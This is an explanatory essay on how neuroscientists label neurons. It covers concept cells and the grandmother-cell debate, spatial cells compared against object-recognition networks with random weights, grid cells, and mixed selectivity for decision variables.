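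The researchers chose the pictures in two stages. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers identified the pictures that made at least one neuron respond. They then ran a testing session, often on the same day, with three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. If too few pictures qualified, they added the ones with the strongest responses. A typical testing session had about 89 pictures covering 14 people or things.

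Each picture appeared six times, for one second each, in a mixed order. For a cell to count as responding to a picture, its median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared had to be at least two. That median also had to exceed the average count before the pictures appeared by five standard deviations. This strict criterion suits cells that are nearly silent most of the time.

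Across 21 sessions, the electrodes picked up 993 units, which are sets of spikes that sorting software groups by shape. The researchers judged that 343 units were single neurons and that the other 650 combined the spikes of several. In total, 132 of the 993 units responded to at least one picture.

The best-known unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those that showed her with Brad Pitt. It fired about five spikes for a picture of her alone and almost none otherwise. Another patient had a unit that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman. A third unit, probably a mixture of neurons, responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had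 mistaken for the Opera House. The two buildings presumably look alike, but the unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera", which look like neither building.

To test for this kind of invariance systematically, the researchers calculated how well each responsive unit's spike counts separated pictures of the person or thing it had responded to from all the other pictures. The score is the chance that a random picture of that subject produces more spikes than a random picture of something else, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. A unit passed if this score was higher than its score for every one of 99 random sets of the same number of pictures.

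Fifty-one units passed, with scores from 0.76 to 1.00. Choosing the subject after seeing a response biases the scores upward, but only slightly. A unit that responded strongly to one picture out of seven and not to the other six would score only about 0.57, so the invariance seems real.

Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to more than one thing, either two different people or a person and an object. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both an individual and that individual's written name, although the researchers tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions.

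Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Some units responded to two subjects, and a session covered only a tiny part of what a patient could be shown. Their most interesting reason was that they had found any pictures that made the cells respond. If each cell responded to only one of all the things a person knows, half an hour of celebrity photographs should almost never include it.

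### What the number of hits implies

That last point can be made into a calculation. Suppose an experiment records *N* cells while showing *S* pictures, and the average cell responds to a fraction *a* of all pictures. The expected number of hits, meaning pairs of a cell and a picture that produces a response, is

$$\text{expected hits} = N \times S \times a$$

Showing 100 pictures while recording from 100 cells tests 10,000 cell-picture pairs. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so if each concept had one dedicated cell, the fraction of cells responding to a picture, *a*, would be one in a billion. The expected number of hits, or pairs in which the cell responds to the picture, would then be 0.00001 per session, and a team would need about 100,000 sessions to expect one hit. If *a* were 0.5 per cent, the expected number would be 50 per session.

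The dedicated-group version does better, but the size of its groups is limited. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that a typical adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. Dividing a billion neurons equally among 20,000 concepts would give each concept 50,000 neurons.

| Scheme | Neurons active per concept | Response rate | Expected hits |
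|---|---|---|---|
| Single cell | 1 | 0.0000001% | 0.00001 |
| Dedicated groups, 20,000 concepts | 50,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| Sparse code | 5 million | 0.5% | 50 |

Real sessions are much closer to the bottom row. The 34 sessions that Waydo and colleagues analysed averaged 42 units and 88 pictures, or about 3,700 unit-picture pairs. On average, 16.4 pictures produced a response, so there were at least that many hits, while equal dedicated groups would produce about 0.2.

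Familiar faces probably get more than an equal share of neurons, but dedicated groups are still an unlikely explanation for a response rate of 0.5 per cent. Without any sharing, each picture would need its own 5 million neurons, and 100 pictures would take up half of the medial temporal lobe. Patients are unlikely to have devoted that much of it to the things researchers chose to show them.

### Estimates of the response rate

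Waydo and colleagues estimated *a* from 1,425 units in 11 patients. They began by treating every response rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on what each cell did. For one cell that responds to *k* of *S* pictures, the resulting probability density is

$$f(a \mid k) = (S+1)\binom{S}{k}\,a^k(1-a)^{S-k}$$

A cell that responds to none of the 100 pictures still has an average estimated response rate of about 1 per cent, because 100 pictures are too few to rule out such a rate. The researchers therefore extended the calculation to all the cells in a session together, since many unresponsive cells are much stronger evidence of a low rate than one is.

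Their average estimate was 0.54 per cent, with a most likely range of 0.2 to 1 per cent. At 0.54 per cent, a typical picture would activate about 5 million neurons, and each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of the objects an adult recognises. When they lowered the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three, the estimate rose to 1.2 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that all cells share the same response rate, and the data fit that assumption poorly. At a shared rate of 0.54 per cent, an average session should have had about 16 responsive units, but it had only about eight. The responses were concentrated in fewer cells than a shared rate predicts.

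Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, examined this problem using later recordings. They found that a single shared rate fitted extremely badly, while a model with two rates fitted the hippocampus well. In that model, 7 per cent of hippocampal cells respond to 2.6 per cent of pictures, and the other 93 per cent respond to only 0.1 per cent. The average is just under 0.3 per cent, which is within Waydo and colleagues' range, but hardly any cell is average. For 1,000 cells and 97 pictures, the typical number in these screening sessions, the model predicts roughly the following:

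| Group | Cells | No response | One picture | Two or more pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More active | 70 | 5 | 14 | 50 |
| Nearly silent | 930 | 844 | 82 | 4 |

Because papers describe the cells that respond, their samples are seriously biased towards the more active group, which here makes up over 40 per cent of those cells but only 7 per cent of the population. Nearly all the cells that respond to several pictures come from that group. Most cells that respond to exactly one picture come from the nearly silent group, and they might well respond to other things in a longer session. When Magyar and Collins allowed for units that contain two neurons, the contrast between the groups became stronger, with 96 per cent of cells responding to about 0.06 per cent of pictures.

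Magyar and Collins don't call these two groups cell types. They present two rates as the simplest useful approximation and note that the data can't separate groups with similar rates. The fit was also worse in some neighbouring regions, especially the parahippocampal cortex. The groups may also depend on the pictures used. A cell that is nearly silent for famous people might be much more active for musical tunes, or vice versa.

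### Chosen pictures and quiet cells

Two biases probably make the published rates too high. The first is that the pictures show celebrities, landmarks and relatives, all familiar to the patient. Familiar things may activate more cells than unfamiliar ones, so a random sample of everything a patient could recognise would probably produce fewer responses.

The second source of overestimation is neurons that are never recorded. Waydo and colleagues note that 120 to 140 neurons can lie within range of one kind of electrode in the hippocampus, while researchers typically identify only one to five per electrode. Software can't find a neuron that doesn't spike. If researchers record five of 130 neurons in range, and those five respond at 0.54 per cent while the rest never respond, the true average is about 0.02 per cent. If they record only one, it is about 0.004 per cent.

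That correction matters to the argument because 0.004 per cent is about what would be expected from equal dedicated groups. Waydo and colleagues accordingly call their result an upper bound. But a low average doesn't show that the recorded cells were dedicated. In the 2005 screening sessions, when most pictures showed different subjects, the responsive units responded to an average of 3.1 per cent of the pictures, or about three. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, which used about 105 screening pictures, the median was two. Some of those units will have been mixtures of neurons, and some of the pictures may have been related. Even so, quiet cells mostly leave open the possibility that dedicated neurons exist but haven't been recorded.

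The measured rate could also be too low, because some of the recorded cells may have nothing to do with representing objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, their estimate rose from 0.54 to 0.9 per cent.

An experiment with a different procedure produced a much larger discrepancy. In *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain* (2015), Valdez, Papesh and colleagues suspected that showing the same pictures repeatedly makes neurons more selective, so they used a single, more natural viewing session. Each of their 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala encoded, on average, 26 per cent of the objects. Differences in how the studies define a response could explain part of the discrepancy. Magyar and Collins point out that measures that include small changes in firing can give figures of 30 to 40 per cent for cells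 that rarely respond strongly.

Weak responses may be useful in combination. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 units while showing 25 patients 100 pictures from ten categories. Classifiers trained on the units' joint activity could identify the category of pictures they had not been trained on. A strict threshold helps find concept cells, but it discards some of the information in the population's activity.

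### The dispute over the name

Quian Quiroga and colleagues interpret their results as a sparse code, in which a few neurons are enough to identify the person in a picture but no neuron is dedicated to one person. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers replies that critics keep attacking a theory nobody holds. He argues that grandmother cells were always meant to encode *familiar* things, so the theory doesn't require the brain to have a cell ready for every new face or thought. Bowers is right about this, and also that losing one neuron is not a problem if a group of neurons encodes the same thing. But the argument from the number of hits applies to groups as well.

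One way out is to make the concept broader. Magyar and Collins mention that the Jennifer Aniston cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in a television series. Perhaps the cell was dedicated after all, to the series or to the memory of an episode. They take this possibility seriously, and they also suggest that one picture may activate many related memories at once. On their account, the response rate is

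$$a = \frac{\text{concepts active at once} \times \text{concepts per cell}}{\text{total concepts stored}}$$

For a million stored concepts and a rate of 0.06 per cent, the number of concepts each cell takes part in, multiplied by the number of concepts active at once, is 600. The recordings determine only this product, so each cell could take part in 600 concepts that become active one at a time, or in one concept while 600 are active together, or the numbers could fall somewhere in between.

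Dedicated groups therefore remain possible, but if the concept can be widened every time a cell responds to something new, no recording could count against the theory. A fairer test would be to define the concept after the first session, then predict which new pictures will activate the cell in the second. For example, a cell for the series should respond to the rest of the cast.

In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich argues that researchers should treat grandmother cells as a failure because the term never acquired a precise meaning, not because anyone disproved them. It was unclear whether such a cell would respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether her voice or the smell of her house would also activate it. Barwich thinks this vagueness hid differences between mechanisms that could produce the same recordings. Barwich also objects that Bowers defends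 the idea mainly by showing that it is plausible, which is too weak a standard for success.

The criticism of the name is persuasive, but it is less damaging to the findings about concept cells, because researchers reported a threshold, a count and an estimated response rate that others can check.

### Exemplar, axis and region codes for faces

Faces allow a more precise version of the dispute, because researchers can describe a face with numbers. Each number might measure a feature such as face length or skin tone, and together they give the face a position in a "face space". An exemplar code has cells that respond to one person, wherever the pictures of that person fall in this space. In an axis code, a cell's firing rate rises steadily along one direction:

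$$r = b + w \cdot x$$

Here *x* is the face's position relative to the average face, *w* is the cell's preferred direction and *b* is its response to the average face. A cell with *b* = 10 and *w* = (0.8, 0.6) fires at a rate of 18 for both a face at (10, 0) and a quite different one at (4, 8). Identifying a person therefore requires a population code, which combines the responses of many cells. The best-known evidence for such a code is Chang and Tsao's 2017 recordings from the macaque's inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area.

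An axis cell can easily look like an exemplar cell. Suppose researchers show pictures of 50 celebrities and say that a cell "selects" anyone whose pictures produce a response at least two standard deviations above the cell's average. If the celebrities' positions along the cell's axis follow a bell curve, about one of the 50 will qualify. The cell will appear dedicated to the celebrity whose features put them farthest along the axis.

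In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues used that criterion along with a statistical test for differences between people. They showed 12 patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities and analysed 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. They counted 155 as identity neurons, of which 53 were selective for one celebrity and 102 for several. The statistical test alone would pass about 79 neurons by chance. The count of 155 is clearly higher, but many of the individual neurons could be mislabelled.

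To see what the people each neuron responded to had in common, Cao and colleagues passed the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces and used its activations to make a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons that responded selectively to several celebrities, those celebrities all fell in one region of the map. The researchers call this a region code. The neuron's response is high inside that region, whereas in an axis code it keeps rising in one direction. The researchers also tested for an axis code directly and found it in no more neurons than expected by chance.

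A region drawn around a neuron's existing responses may describe them without predicting new ones, so the researchers also tested a second set of faces, all of strangers to the patients. Twenty-six neurons had regions that contained some of these new faces. These neurons responded more to the new faces inside their regions than to those outside. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

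A cell that seems to respond to a shared concept may be responding partly to similar appearance, because patients tended to rate people as more closely related when they also looked alike. Aniston and Kudrow, for example, starred in the same television series and both had blonde hair. Among the 62 neurons that Cao and colleagues could compare on both measures, 16 fitted visual similarity only, six fitted conceptual association only, 21 fitted both and 19 fitted neither. The visual neurons responded at 264 milliseconds on average, earlier than the conceptual neurons at 387 and the neurons that responded to only one person at 438. Cao and colleagues suggest that region cells are a step between visual features and the memory of a particular person. The timing supports this order but doesn't show that one group drives the other.

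### Whether the brain uses these cells

A cell can reliably signal that grandmother is present without helping anyone to recognise her. Thomas and French compare such a cell to a light on a food-serving machine that changes colour with the dish being served. The light is perfectly informative, but unplugging it would not change the food. They accept that grandmother cells may exist but doubt that they do much. They cite recordings from monkeys, from which software could still identify trees after the researchers removed the most selective neurons from the data.

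Researchers also looked for patients who had lost the ability to recognise only one familiar person. A review of 79 cases of category-specific loss contained none. Patients lost broad categories, most often living things. The absence of such patients would be strong evidence against grandmother cells if the neurons for one person were clustered together. But if thousands or millions of them are scattered among the neurons for everything else, an injury that destroys a tenth of the tissue will destroy about a tenth of the cells for every concept. No patient would then lose the ability to recognise only their grandmother, even if every one of her cells were essential for recognising her.

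Electrical stimulation is a more direct test, and it has given clear results in the face-selective regions of the visual cortex. In 2006 Afraz, Kiani and Esteky trained monkeys to judge whether a noisy image showed a face. Stimulating clusters of face-selective neurons made the monkeys more likely to choose "face". In 2012 Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two face-selective sites in a patient's fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and the face of the person in front of him appeared to distort. Activity in these regions affects what monkeys and people see. But the current reaches many neurons at once, so neither result shows what a single cell contributes or whether the cells use an exemplar code or an axis code.

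The same evidence doesn't apply to concept cells, which are in a different part of the brain, the medial temporal lobe. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of this region on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. So concept cells probably aren't needed for seeing who is in a picture, and more plausibly play a role in memory.

*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026), a review of the human recordings, proposes that the hippocampus stores sparse, arbitrary links, such as having met a certain person in a certain café, while the neocortex stores ordered knowledge, such as the fact that a café is a kind of business. A cell that responds to a person in any pose or clothing would be useful for such links, because the memory would not depend on how the person looked that day. To show that the brain uses the cells this way, researchers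 would have to silence the scattered neurons that respond to one person and find that this impairs memories of that person more than other memories. An electrode that stimulates everything around its tip can't silence those neurons selectively.

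## Place, border and head-direction cells

Place cells, border cells and head-direction cells are neurons whose firing depends on where an animal is or which way it faces. A place cell fires in one part of a room, or sometimes several. A border cell fires along a wall, and a head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way, wherever it is. *Object-vector coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* (2019) explains that these correlations are so evident that the cells have "simple descriptive names". The names also make it natural to assume that place cells exist to tell an animal where it is. In 2024 three researchers challenged that assumption by showing that many cells of the same kinds appear in AI models for recognising objects in photographs, even in untrained networks.

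### How a cell gets its label

Neuroscientists discovered place cells in 1971 and head-direction cells in 1990, according to the review *Brain and Immune System Part II*. Both responses also occur well beyond the hippocampus. *Space and Memory (Far) Beyond the Hippocampus* reports head-direction responses in at least eleven connected brain regions, so a cell's location in the brain is weak evidence of its function.

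Most of the evidence comes from rodents foraging in empty boxes. Software divides the floor into small squares, calculates how active a cell was in each, and scores the resulting map. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) uses scoring rules from earlier work for its test.

For place cells, the researchers counted firing fields, the patches of floor where a unit is active. A patch qualified as a field if it covered at least 10 pixels of the map and at most half the environment. They took these limits from Tanni, de Cothi and Barry's *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population correspond to rate* (2022), which analysed recordings from rats in large enclosures.

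For head direction, they drew an arrow for each of 24 directions, made its length equal to the unit's average activity in that direction, and averaged the arrows. In its usual form, the score is

$$R = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the activity in direction $\theta_k$ and $e^{i\theta_k}$ stands for an arrow of length one pointing that way. If a cell fires equally in every direction, the arrows cancel and the score is 0. A cell that fires in only one direction scores 1. Quite broad tuning still does well. A cell whose rate follows 1 + cos θ, and so falls to zero only when the animal faces exactly the wrong way, scores 0.5.

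The border score compares a unit's average activity near a wall, *b*, with its average activity in the middle of the room, *c*. The standard formula is (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), calculated for each wall, and the unit's score is the highest result. Luo and colleagues called a unit border-like if it scored above 0.5, which means it was more than three times as active near at least one wall as in the middle.

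Under these rules, one unit can easily be labelled both a place cell and a border cell. For example, a unit active only in a 5-by-5 patch in one corner of a 17-by-17 map has a valid place field, because the patch covers 25 squares. If the zone beside each wall is three squares deep, the unit is active in 15 of the 51 squares along the nearest wall but only 4 of the 121 in the middle. Its border score is about 0.80, so it is also a border cell.

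*Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric*, a study of simulated navigation, used a stricter rule. It also required the centre of a place field to move by no more than 5 per cent of the arena's size when the head direction changed. A unit that responds to a poster seen from one angle could pass the first rule but would probably fail this one.

### The test in object-recognition networks

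Luo and colleagues tested three image networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, each both trained for object recognition and with random weights.

The researchers built a virtual laboratory in a game engine and moved a camera to 289 points in a square area inside it. At each point the camera took 24 pictures, one every 15 degrees, for a total of 6,936. The network processed each picture separately, without any information about movement or earlier pictures.

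Many units in VGG-16 met the criteria for place, border or head-direction cells, in both early and late layers. Most units had mixed selectivity, and a large group responded to both place and direction. The networks with random weights also contained units with these spatial responses.

The researchers then tested how much spatial information each layer contained. They used the layer's activations to fit a linear regression, called a decoder, that predicted the camera's coordinates, direction and distance from the nearest wall. When they fitted the decoder on 30 per cent of the points, or about 87, and tested it on points not used for fitting, its errors were far below those from random guesses or always guessing the middle. VGG-16 with random weights did somewhat worse than the trained version but still located the camera well.

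Finally, they ranked the units by their place, direction or border scores, removed the highest-scoring ones and fitted new decoders to the rest. Performance barely changed even when they removed a large proportion, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder reduced performance more, although decoding was still possible.

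This result does not establish Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the "spatial" units are superfluous. A position in a room is only two numbers, and a network layer can have thousands of units. If 1,000 units each gave an independent and equally noisy estimate of position, removing 100 would raise the error by only about 5 per cent, even if those 100 did nothing but signal position. Each new decoder could also make full use of the remaining units, while an animal that suddenly lost its place cells could not refit the rest of its brain. The test shows that information about location is spread widely across these networks, but not which units a navigating system would rely on.

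### What a random network can rule out

An untrained network passes because two pictures taken a few centimetres apart look nearly the same, so they usually produce nearly the same activations. A unit's activation therefore tends to change smoothly across the floor, and if the network sets negative values to zero, the unit is often active in only one patch or a few. Activations also tend to change smoothly as the camera turns. Any system that receives pictures of a room is likely to contain units with place fields, whatever its purpose.

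These networks are thus a null model for functional categories. If units in a system with no spatial function meet a criterion, meeting it is not evidence of a spatial function. Researchers have since applied similar random-weight controls to learned features in AI models.

The more units in a null model qualify as place cells, the weaker the label is as evidence of what the brain's cells are for. Suppose 60 per cent of the cells in a brain region qualify. If 5 per cent of units in a random network also qualify, the brain's proportion is twelve times as high, and the difference needs explaining. If 50 per cent of the network's units qualify, the brain's proportion is only 1.2 times as high, and the label provides almost no evidence of what the cells are for.

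Real place cells might still serve navigation, even if their tuning comes from random wiring. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* treats such networks as a possible model of the hippocampus itself, partly because learned, dedicated connections don't easily explain many of the things rodent place cells do.

### The reviewers' objections

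The journal eLife published the paper in August 2024 along with its reviews. The journal's assessment described the findings as important but the direct evidence for the conclusion as incomplete.

One of the reviewers, in the published reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, accepted the networks as an important null hypothesis but objected that Luo and colleagues had not compared them with recordings from brains. To dismiss the brain's spatial cells, they would need to show that those cells are no better tuned than the units in the network. The reviewer doubted that they would find this, for several reasons:

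- **Place:** Units tuned to place regardless of direction were a small minority in the network, but they are common in the hippocampus. The network's examples were also more weakly tuned.
- **Borders:** The network's border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle. Many real border cells don't depend on direction.
- **Head direction:** The network's direction units also varied a lot with location, which suggests that they were responding to something visible in the room. Most real head-direction cells barely depend on location.

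Head-direction cells also behave as a group. When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, the preferred directions of all the cells rotate together, even those of cells that fire when the animal faces away from it. If the cells were separate visual detectors, we would not expect them to rotate together.

Another reviewer pointed out that spatial cells keep working in the dark. An image network in the dark would receive the same black picture at every point, so all its maps would be flat. The reviewer also noted that rodents probably have worse vision than these networks, and worried that distinctive patterns on the walls of the virtual box had made the task unusually easy.

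A third reviewer thought that fitting decoders to location had in effect turned the networks into navigation systems. Luo and colleagues replied that linear decoders are standard in neuroscience and that the untrained networks gave similar results. A simpler answer is that fitting a decoder doesn't change the network's weights, and the place, border and direction scores don't involve the decoder.

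They mainly replied that they had never proposed a model of the brain. They meant the work as a cautionary tale, and a null model doesn't have to reproduce everything place cells do. They also planned further experiments with blurred images, different rooms and tests of remapping (the way place cells change their firing fields when the environment changes).

This is a convincing defence of the null model. But the paper also says that intuitive cell types should be "relegated to history", and that claim does need a comparison with real cells. It must also be reconciled with the experiments, cited by the reviewers, in which manipulating place cells changed animals' behaviour.

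*Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code* (Peyrache, Schieferstein and Buzsáki, 2017) showed that head-direction neurons can appear to carry information about location because walls restrict how an animal moves. A rat beside a wall spends more time facing along it, so a cell that responds only to direction will fire more in some parts of the box than in others. The paper also concluded that head-direction neurons in one brain region, the postsubiculum, did carry true spatial information.

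Vision also influences real place cells. Using a virtual copy of their largest enclosure, Tanni and colleagues found that place-cell activity changed across the floor at the same rate as the rats' view. Place fields were small and numerous near the walls, where the view changes quickly, and larger and more spread out in the middle. This fits Luo and colleagues' suggestion that sensory processing plays a larger role than researchers had assumed, though it can't explain cells that keep firing in the dark.

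Passing the planned remapping test would be harder, but it wouldn't show that place cells are for navigation either. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* reports remapping in a network that learns a map of space. But *Time Makes Space* (2024) reports place fields and remapping in a network trained only to recall and complete sensory experiences. This suggests that memory could produce them too.

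### Why grid cells are a stronger case

Luo and colleagues' analysis left out grid cells, which researchers discovered in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region closely connected to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many spots on the floor, which form a repeating triangular pattern. In a 2026 review of the theory, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington argue that these cells serve path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room.

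Their argument depends mainly on how the cells relate to one another. Grid cells come in a handful of groups called modules. All the cells in a module have nearly the same spacing and orientation but differ in where their grid pattern sits on the floor.

A one-dimensional version shows why that would be useful. In a corridor, one module might have three cells (A1 to A3) that each fire every 30 centimetres, and another might have four cells (B1 to B4) that each fire every 40.

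| Position | Active cells | Active cells after a 10 cm step to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | A2, B2 | A3, B3 |
| 40 cm | A2, B1 | A3, B2 |
| 70 cm | A2, B4 | A3, B1 |
| 100 cm | A2, B3 | A3, B4 |

A step to the right moves the activity from A2 to A3 wherever the animal is, so the same connections can update the map everywhere. The first module alone can't distinguish the four positions, but the two modules together can. Their seven cells cover 120 centimetres before the pattern repeats, while a code with one place cell per position would need twelve cells. Adding a five-cell module with a spacing of 50 centimetres would extend the range to six metres.

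If the brain needed only an accurate code for position, this arrangement would be a poor choice, because any two spots that produce the same response in one cell also do so in every other cell in its module. Models that optimise only for an efficient code can produce honeycomb patterns, but the patterns tend to fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees, which recordings don't show. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the patterns line up once the model also has to path-integrate. Path integration therefore explains the cells' alignment, which is otherwise puzzling. It is much easier to explain why a cell fires in one part of the room, and many rival theories can do so.

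A single cell's honeycomb pattern is weaker evidence. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) examined three networks, including an image classifier, and Dorrell and Whittington mention a concern that the "grid cells" in one famous navigation network are no more grid-like than smoothed noise. Claims about grid cells need a random-network control as much as claims about place cells do.

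Grid patterns seem harder to produce than place fields. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trained a network from ten different seeds and found an average of 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) and 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19). Without the rule that each unit must be either excitatory or inhibitory, no unit passed the grid test, but place cells still appeared.

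In the leading theory of how the brain path-integrates, some cells fire in a grid pattern and also respond to a direction of movement. When the animal moves in that direction, they pass activity to grid cells whose patterns are shifted the same way. Researchers have found cells with this combined tuning, and their connections, as estimated from spike timing, match the predicted shift.

Evidence that animals use grid cells is less direct. In mice, deleting a receptor from the region disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration. *Anchoring of grid fields selectively enhances localisation by path integration* (Clark et al.) linked grid cells' encoding of position to better performance on tasks that require it. In another experiment, reported by Technology Networks in 2025, the grid map's orientation drifted during long searches, and the drift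 predicted the direction in which the animals set off for home. *Dynamic Reference Frames in the Brain's Internal Map*, carboncopiesorg's summary of what appears to be the same experiment, adds that the grid patterns re-anchored to a lever in 23 of 24 sessions while the relations between cells stayed the same.

Reviewers thought the 2026 paper overstated this evidence, because path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and the deletion experiment has other interpretations. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to soften the claim. The reviewers also noted small but consistent differences in spacing and orientation within modules, and weaker grids in large or three-dimensional spaces. Dorrell and Whittington still favour path integration because they think it explains the most findings.

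Some artificial networks trained to path-integrate develop grid-like units, but other units, which fire in parallel bands across the floor, seem to do the path integration, and the network can still work without its grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington think the brain works differently and regard the discrepancy as unresolved.

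## Neurons tuned to task variables

A decision can depend on what an animal sees, what it expects, what each option is worth and how sure the animal is. Researchers call these task variables. Some neurons in association cortex, the parts of the cortex that mainly combine information from other areas, follow choice, value or confidence. Calling them choice cells, value cells and confidence cells implies that each kind forms a separate group. The largest test so far, in mice, found separate groups in only a few cortical regions, although it used a single simple task and could have missed some.

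### Why mixing variables is useful

Suppose a mouse sees a light on the left or right, and a tone tells it whether to turn towards the light or away from it. Three neurons respond with these firing rates:

| Light | Rule | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | towards | 15 | 15 | 15 | left |
| left | away | 15 | 5 | 5 | right |
| right | towards | 5 | 15 | 5 | right |
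| right | away | 5 | 5 | 15 | left |

Neuron 1's firing rate depends on the light, and neuron 2's depends on the rule. On a graph with one neuron's rate on each axis, the four conditions are the corners of a square. A linear readout is a simple model of a cell that receives input from these neurons and fires if a weighted sum of their rates passes a threshold. On the graph, the model cell fires for the corners on one side of a straight line.

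There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into "fire" and "don't fire". A straight line can make 14 of them: all or none of the corners (2 ways), one corner alone (4), three corners (4) and two neighbouring corners (4). The other two group diagonally opposite corners, and these are the ones the mouse needs to turn the correct way. Both pairs of opposite corners have average rates of 10 and 10, so any weighted sum has the same average for both pairs. The sum therefore can't be above the threshold for both corners of one pair and below it for both corners of the other.

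Neuron 3's firing rate follows the product of the two variables, if left and "towards" count as +1 and right and "away" as −1. Adding this rate as a third axis lifts two opposite corners of the square above the other two, which turns the square into a tetrahedron. A flat plane can separate any set of a tetrahedron's corners from the rest, so all 16 divisions are now possible.

Neuron 3 has nonlinear mixed selectivity. A neuron that followed the *sum* of the two variables would also have mixed selectivity, but a linear readout could already compute that sum from neurons 1 and 2. A neuron that fires only for a left light under the "towards" rule would work just as well as one that follows the exact product. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports cells much like this in mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward.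 Each cell tended to respond to one particular combination of cues, and a fairly small number of cells accurately represented the direction of the reward.

*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also represent information more reliably, even when the animal never has to combine the variables, and reports supporting evidence from monkeys.

None of this shows whether neurons come in groups. If each neuron in the table stood for a hundred identical cells, the brain would have three distinct groups and could make all 16 divisions. If each neuron in a population instead followed a different weighted sum of light and rule, the population would have no groups and could still make only 14. Grouping has to be tested separately because it is a property of the population, while mixed selectivity, which resembles what AI researchers call polysemanticity,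 is a property of single neurons.

### Two studies against separate groups

Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order, then either recognise or reproduce the sequence. To find out whether the brain's information about a variable depended on cells with an obvious preference, they removed those preferences from the data. For example, they added noise until each neuron's average response was the same in the recognition and recall tasks.

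They could still decode the variable from the population, and accuracy improved as they included more neurons. The table shows how. Without neuron 1, neither of the remaining neurons has an average preference for a left or right light. But the light is on the left if neurons 2 and 3 fire at the same rate, and on the right if their rates differ. Reading this out takes a further nonlinear step. A researcher who kept only neurons with a clear preference for one side would have discarded neurons 2 and 3.

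Rigotti and colleagues also found that the activity had fewer independent dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes, although the objects could still be decoded from it. This suggests that nonlinear mixing matters for performance, but the evidence is only correlational. A lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the change in activity.

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland tested directly whether neurons fall into groups in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (2014). Rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow, while the researchers recorded from the posterior parietal cortex. Many neurons responded to both the rat's choice and the type of stimulus.

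The researchers treated each neuron's responses as an arrow in a space of possible response patterns and measured the angles between each arrow and its nearest neighbours. If neurons formed groups, their nearest neighbours would point in almost the same direction, making the angles smaller than those between random arrows, but the angles were about the same. The population carried information about both variables without any sign of separate choice cells and stimulus cells.

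### The evidence for groups in frontal cortex

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Nature, 2019). They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region important for evaluating options, while rats made decisions that varied in difficulty and expected reward. They clustered the neurons without using a model of the decision and found distinct groups. They then compared each group's responses with a model of the rats' behaviour and found that each group matched one variable, such as confidence.

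They also improved the angle test. If most neurons respond strongly to one variable and weakly to the rest, their arrows will point in similar directions even without groups. They therefore used a null model with the same overall shape as the data, with more spread in some directions than in others, but no clusters. The real neurons were still closer to their neighbours than this model predicted.

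The study's most convincing measurement didn't depend on clustering. The researchers identified neurons that send fibres to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in learning and action, and found that they carried one variable, the value of the chosen option given both the reward and the chance of being right. If neurons mixed variables purely at random, there would be no reason to expect their responses to match their wiring.

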